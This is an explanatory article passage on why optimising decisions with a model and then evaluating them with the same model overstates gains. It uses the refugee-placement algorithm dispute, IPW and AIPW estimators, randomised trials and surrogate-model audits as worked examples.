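Bastani and colleagues surveyed ten years of *Management Science*, a leading journal for research that combines data analysis with optimisation. A keyword search found 875 papers, a language model narrowed these to 111, and the researchers read those in full. Of the 111, 55 reported, as a main result, an improvement from optimising a decision with a model estimated from data. All but two of these 55 relied on model-based evaluation.

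Of those 53 papers, 35 used exactly the same model to choose the policy and to evaluate it. The other 18 used a model of the same type with re-estimated parameters. The most common justification, in 25 papers, was that the model predicted accurately. Another 19 cited stable results when the model was refitted to different samples, and 7 cited good calibration. Only 4 trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data. Nine gave a confidence interval for the improvement, but none accounted for the effect of optimising. None of the 53 used data from a randomised trial.

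The survey covers one journal, and only papers whose abstracts reported an improvement. It shows how common the method is, but not how many of the reported improvements are false.

### Why the usual safeguards can fail

In the earlier dose example, the false gain arose because no straight line could follow the true curve. Bastani and colleagues also give an example in which the model can match the truth exactly. Refugees are placed in one of two towns, A and B, and have one feature x, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose x measures education and the outcome is an earnings score relative to the average. In both towns the score is 10x plus noise, so no placement policy can raise the average score.

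Officials placed refugees at random in the past, but sent 99% of them to B. The analyst fits the model

predicted score = β₁t + β₂x + β₃tx,

where t is 1 for town B and 0 for town A. The correct coefficients are 0, 10 and 0. But for everyone in B, x and tx are the same number, so those records show only that β₂ and β₃ add up to 10. The analyst uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. Coefficients of 10 and 0 have a sum of squares of 100, while 5 and 5 have a sum of only 50. If the penalty outweighs the scant evidence from town A, the fitted model is therefore close to 5x + 5tx.

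| Refugee | True average score in either town | Predicted score in A | Predicted score in B | Policy's choice | Predicted gain over B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x = −1 | −10 | −5 | −10 | A | 5 |
| x = 1 | 10 | 5 | 10 | B | 0 |

The model wrongly predicts that town A halves the disadvantage of having little education, so the policy sends everyone with a negative x there. The predicted gain averages 2.0 points per refugee, but the true gain is zero.

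The usual checks don't reveal the mistake. The predictions are wrong only for the 1% of past refugees who went to A, so the mistake adds just 0.25 to the mean squared error, which is small compared with the scores' variance of more than 100. Past placement was random, and the model family includes the true model. Splitting the sample doesn't help either, because a second model fitted to the other half divides the coefficient in the same way and also predicts a gain of about 2.0.

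Bastani and colleagues prove that the false gain can stay above a fixed amount, here about 1.3, even as the number of records grows, the prediction error shrinks to zero and models trained on separate samples give increasingly similar predictions. The proof requires the share of refugees in town A to shrink as the records accumulate. If the share stayed at 1%, there would eventually be enough records from A to correct the model. So a model of the right type isn't always misleading, but we can't tell from its accuracy and stability whether it has enough data about the actions the policy will choose.

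### Using only outcomes that happened

Model-free evaluation avoids predicted outcomes. Its basic form is inverse probability weighting (IPW), which uses only the cases where the past action matches the policy's recommendation:

IPW estimate = (1/n) × sum over matching cases of (outcome / probability of the action taken).

Here n is the total number of cases, including those that don't match. Suppose officials placed 100 refugees at random, each with a 20% chance of going to town A and an 80% chance of going to town B. A new policy would send 50 of them to each town.

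| | Policy recommends A | Policy recommends B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refugees | 50 | 50 |
| Went to the recommended town | 10 | 40 |
| Of these, found work | 5 | 12 |
| Weighted number in work | 5/0.2 = 25 | 12/0.8 = 15 |

The estimated employment rate under the policy is (25 + 15)/100, or 40%. The simple rate among the 50 matching refugees is 34%, which is too low because most of them went to B, where a smaller share found work. Weighting corrects this because a refugee recommended for A has a one-in-five chance of being a match and counts five times if they are one, so each counts once on average.

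The doubly robust version, augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW), starts from the model's predictions and uses the matching cases to correct them:

AIPW estimate = average of [f̂(x, π(x)) + match × (outcome − f̂(x, π(x))) / probability],

where "match" is 1 for a matching case and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model predicts that 70% of the refugees recommended for A will find work there, and 30% of those recommended for B. The model-based estimate is 50%. Of the 10 matching refugees in A, the model predicted 7 in work and only 5 were, so the correction is −2/0.2 = −10 people. In B, it predicted 12 and 12 were. The AIPW estimate is (50 − 10)/100, or 40%.

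"Doubly robust" means that, with enough data, the estimate is right if either the model or the probabilities are right. When officials placed people at random with known probabilities, AIPW is unbiased however poor the model is, provided the analyst chose the policy and fitted the model without using the outcomes in the evaluation data. A better model makes the estimate more precise because the weights multiply smaller errors.

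Both methods remove the bias but increase the variance. In the example, one more person in work among the 10 matches in A would raise the estimate by 5 percentage points. The variance grows with the number of actions. With 1,000 refugees and 43 equally likely locations, only about 23 would match, and an employment rate based on 23 people has a standard error of about 10 points. Bastani and colleagues describe a "medium data" range, with enough records to fit a model that looks accurate but too few for a precise model-free check. The analyst must then choose between a precise estimate that may be badly biased and an unbiased one that may be too noisy to show that the first is wrong.

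Model-free methods also require that every action the policy recommends had some chance of being taken in the past. A hotel that has always charged £200 on busy nights can't use its records to evaluate a price of £150 on those nights. If the past actions weren't randomised, the analyst has to estimate their probabilities, and leaving out a factor that influenced them biases the result.

### The dispute over matching refugees to places

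In *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (2018), Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues proposed using machine learning to decide where refugees should settle. They fitted a separate model for each location to predict a refugee's chance of finding work there. An optimiser then assigned families to locations to maximise the average chance that at least one member would find work, without sending more families to any location than it had actually received.

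Bansak and colleagues tested a method for assigning refugees to destinations, using data on 919 refugees who had arrived in the United States in the third quarter of 2016 and had no family ties that fixed their destination. The actual employment rate after 90 days was 34%, and the predicted rate under the new assignment was 48%, a relative increase of about 41%. In Switzerland, the actual employment rate in the third year was 15%, and the predicted rate was 26%. Both predicted rates came from the same models that had chosen the assignments. The researchers acknowledged that they had not tested the method on new arrivals and that it should ideally undergo a randomised trial.

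Bastani and colleagues then built a simulation that resembled the US data but in which no assignment could help. They set each refugee's chance of finding work at

½ × (refugee's prospects) + ½ × (location's prospects).

If two refugees have job prospects of 0.8 and 0.2, and two towns have job prospects of 0.6 and 0.4, the expected number in work is 1.0 whichever refugee goes to which town. Researchers trained three kinds of model on 33,000 simulated refugees and optimised the placement of 1,000 others among 43 locations, repeating the process 250 times. Model-based evaluation produced estimated gains of around 60%, although the true gain was always zero.

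The false gains were largest for boosted trees, the model type used in the 2018 study, and smaller for the other two. Refitting the models to resampled training data, a check another research group had used, did not reliably remove the false gains. Inverse probability weighting (IPW) gave correct estimates on average, but with 1,000 refugees the estimates varied too much to be useful.

The simulation shows that this kind of evaluation can show a large gain when there is none. Bastani and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove the gains from 2018 were false. Real refugees may do better in one place than another, whereas the simulated ones had no reason to. In the Swiss data, for example, speaking French helped African refugees more in French-speaking cantons than in German-speaking ones.

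### The reply on real data

Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* with model-free estimates from the US records. They first used the original models and assignments, this time for four quarters of arrivals. They then repeated the estimates for all of 2016 with a different type of model. In some versions, they pooled locations that each received under 1% of refugees, to avoid very large weights. In another, they assigned each family on arrival instead of at the end of the period.

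They also used a variant called AIPW-local, which replaces the historical probability of each placement with the share of refugees recommended for that place who actually went there. If the historical probability for town A was 20%, but 12 of the 50 refugees recommended for it happened to go there, AIPW-local would use 24% instead.

The table shows the estimated gain in the employment rate in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The actual rate was about 34%.

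| Version | Model-based | IPW | AIPW | AIPW-local |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original models | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) |
| Original models, small locations pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) | 14.7 (5.1 to 24.3) |
| New models | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| New models, small locations pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) | 10.1 (2.7 to 17.5) |
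| New models, assignment on arrival | 6.8 | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) | 8.0 (1.0 to 15.0) |

They ran ten versions, including some in which they estimated the placement probabilities from refugees' features. All 30 model-free estimates were positive, ranging from 1.6 to 20.7 points. Six of the intervals contain zero, and a seventh has a lower bound that rounds to zero. The model-based estimate was higher than the AIPW estimate in only three of the ten versions, so it was not consistently too optimistic.

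These results make a real gain likely, but its size is very uncertain. For the original models, even the narrowest interval runs from 1 to 21 points, so the true gain could be a tenth of the model-based figure or well above it. The 30 estimates also use largely the same refugees, so they aren't independent confirmations. The variance formula assumes that each refugee is placed independently, although families move together. If relatives tend to have similar employment outcomes, the intervals are too narrow.

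Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models avoided over-optimism because their predictions were cautious. Boosting limits how far each tree can move a prediction, which may flatten the differences between locations. The predictions would then still differ enough to identify a good assignment but would underestimate its benefit. Their newer models are Bayesian, so each prediction is shrunk towards typical values. Selection then causes no bias on average if the prior is right, as with Smith and Winkler's remedy.

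This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The ridge example shows that pulling predictions towards the average can also create false differences, if predictions for a rarely used town are pulled further than those for a commonly used one. Boosted trees also produced the largest false gains in the simulation. Whether pulling predictions towards the average helps depends on the data as well as the type of model, so the 2018 evaluation method remains unreliable even if its US result was roughly right.

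### Policies that are easier to verify

One response to noisy evaluations is to choose a policy that past data can evaluate precisely. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, trade the expected gain against the expected z-score, which is the gain divided by its standard error. They estimate the gain over past practice as

average of outcome × (W − 1), where W = (new probability of the action taken) / (old probability).

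If the new policy treats a person with the same probability as before, W is 1 and that person contributes neither gain nor noise.

Suppose a hospital gave a treatment to a random half of 200 patients, who fall into two groups of 100. The treatment raises a health score by 10 points in group 1 and by 1 point in group 2. Scores have a standard deviation of 20 among the treated and among the untreated patients in each group. Each group's scores are measured from the midpoint between its treated and untreated averages.

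| New policy | Average gain per patient | Standard error | Expected z-score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat everyone | 2.75 | 1.41 | 1.9 |
| Treat all of group 1 and a random half of group 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

Treating everyone is slightly better, but its expected z-score is just below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The second policy is 0.25 points worse but more likely to reach significance, because it leaves out a group that adds as much noise as the first group but only a tenth of the gain.

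In general, the policy with the highest expected z-score makes small changes to past practice where confidence is high, and often keeps some randomness. Moving from this policy towards the one with the highest expected gain always lowers the z-score. Under rather unusual conditions, the z-score of the highest-gain policy can fall towards zero as the number of people grows.

The method uses predictions to choose a policy, then evaluates that policy on held-out outcomes. Poor predictions can therefore lead to a useless policy, but they don't bias the estimate of its gain. The evidence for the method comes from simulations. Like other cautious methods, it tends to leave current practice unchanged where the benefit is hardest to measure, even if the benefit is large.

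### Randomised trials and staggered rollouts

A randomised trial provides the missing comparison directly and uses data more efficiently than IPW. If a trial places 2,000 refugee families and assigns half of them by the policy, about 1,000 outcomes are available for evaluating it. If 2,000 past families were spread evenly at random over Switzerland's 26 cantons, IPW could use only about 77 outcomes, because only that many families would have gone where the policy recommends.

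Switzerland tested refugee matching in such a trial. Immigration Policy Lab (2018), the research group behind the algorithm, announced a test shortly after publishing the original claim. Between January 2020 and June 2023, the State Secretariat for Migration randomly gave about 2,000 cases either a recommendation optimised for employment or one that imitated the existing procedure. Neither the placement officers nor the refugees knew which kind each case had received. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) reports that the optimised recommendations raised employment.

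This trial is stronger evidence that matching can work than any estimate from past records, because it doesn't rely on a model of the missing outcomes or on assumptions about how officers used to place people. The gain could be a different size in the United States, where the jobs, refugees and placement rules differ. The trial also began just before the COVID-19 pandemic changed the labour market. Both groups faced the same conditions, so the comparison is still fair, but the effect could be different in ordinary years.

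A trial can also test the whole process instead of the algorithm alone. The Swiss officers made the final decisions, so the result reflects any recommendations they rejected. Whether staff follow the recommendations can matter more than the quality of the predictions. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, describes another Swiss experiment, in which caseworkers received advice on which employment programme would best suit each jobseeker. They largely ignored the advice, and it had no effect.

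Trial results can take years to arrive, and the algorithm may have changed by then. The Swiss results appeared more than eight years after the original claim. A trial on a small share of people can also miss effects that appear only at full scale. For example, if an algorithm sends every refugee with the same skills to the same town, they may compete for the same jobs. IPW and AIPW can miss these effects too, because they assume that one person's placement doesn't affect another's outcome.

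When an organisation can't randomise individuals, it can introduce the system in different regions in a random order. At each stage, evaluators compare the regions with the system to those still waiting for it, so a recession that hits every region equally doesn't distort the result. But if managers choose the order and start with the regions most likely to succeed, the comparison will favour the system. Precision depends heavily on the number of regions, so the rollout of medicine distribution in five districts of Sierra Leone gave only a rough estimate.

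### Auditing the options the model selects

We can't observe how the same refugee would have fared in another town, so measuring the effect of a placement requires a comparison group. Designers of molecules, materials or computer programs have an easier task, because they can measure the quality of a chosen design directly. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) shows which designs to test to find out whether a surrogate model is safe to use.

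They first prove that a surrogate with a nearly perfect R² can select the worst possible design. Suppose half of N designs are worth 1 and the other half are worth 0. The surrogate predicts every value correctly, except that it gives one worthless design a score of 1.1. The squared error is 1.1², and the total variation is N/4, so

R² = 1 − 4 × 1.1²/N.

With 10,000 designs, R² is above 0.999, but the optimiser picks the worthless design because it has the highest score. Inaccurate forecasts can also lead to the right choice, as Model B's route forecasts did.

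Testing a random sample of designs has the same weakness as R². Suppose the surrogate badly overestimates 1% of designs, and the optimiser picks the highest-scoring of 100. There is a 63% chance that the pool contains at least one overestimated design, which the optimiser may pick because its score is too high. To show from a random sample that at most 5% of selections will be bad, the designer has to establish that the surrogate badly overestimates no more than about 1 design in 2,000. This takes about 6,000 tests without a failure, at 95% confidence.

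Ma and Zhao's audit instead imitates the search. In each round, the designer draws a fresh pool of candidates, uses the surrogate to select one and tests only that one. The designer wants to know the failure rate among selected designs, and these tests sample those designs directly, so 59 tests without a failure are enough for the same guarantee.

The evaluation of the audit covered three tasks with known true scores for every option: 1,152 settings for one machine-learning program, 576 for another, and 15,625 neural network designs. It involved training 432 surrogates of six types. The audit used in this comparison also tests one new random design in each round and records how often the random design beats the selected one by more than a set tolerance.

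With 120 rounds, the rank correlation between the audit result and actual regret was 0.80 to 0.94, depending on the task and the training data. For R² it was 0.59 to 0.80 on the first two tasks but only 0.33 to 0.38 on the neural networks. A high correlation is expected for the audit, because it measures almost the same thing as regret. It is more useful to know that a fairly small audit was a better guide than R² in every condition.

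Two surrogates from the second task show why each fitted model needs its own audit. They were the same type of model, trained by the same procedure, and they overestimated 24.7% and 25.2% of random options. When each was used to select the best of 1,000 options, the selected option was never overestimated with the first surrogate and always overestimated with the second.

### What audits save and what they cost

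Ma and Zhao measured how much a surrogate reduced the testing needed to find neural networks in the top 1%. Testing designs at random takes about 100 tests per success. When the surrogate selected one design from every 100, about a quarter of its selections were in the top 1%, so each success took about 4 tests, or 25 times fewer.

This figure leaves out the 200 tests used to train the surrogate and the 120 used to audit it. When they are included, the saving is sixfold for someone who wants 25 good designs and 14-fold for someone who wants 100. A search that learns from its own results would also need fewer tests than random selection, so the advantage over the best existing practice is probably smaller.

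The number of tests an audit needs depends on what it has to guarantee. Showing that selected designs nearly always reach a certain quality takes a hundred or so tests. Showing that the surrogate rarely misses a much better design takes far more, because it requires searching for rare designs that the surrogate missed. For pools of 100 designs and a failure rate of at most 10%, this takes at least 5,990 tests. Ma and Zhao prove that no other kind of audit can do it with far fewer tests in the worst case.

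Ma and Zhao also set a rule for the search: predictions may suggest what to test next, but only real tests may support a conclusion. In one experiment, a search that relied on a biased surrogate reported a score of 0.43 for a choice whose true score was 0.34. When a search tested its candidates, the same surrogate led to wasted tests but did not invalidate the reported results. Ma and Zhao also construct a case in which a program treats its own predictions as measurements and reaches full confidence in the wrong answer without running any tests.

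An audit applies only to one fitted model and one kind of candidate, so designers have to repeat it after retraining the model or changing the search. Ma and Zhao tested this by auditing surrogates for one image-recognition task and then using them for two others. Repeating the 120-test audit gave a valid guarantee in all 24 cases.
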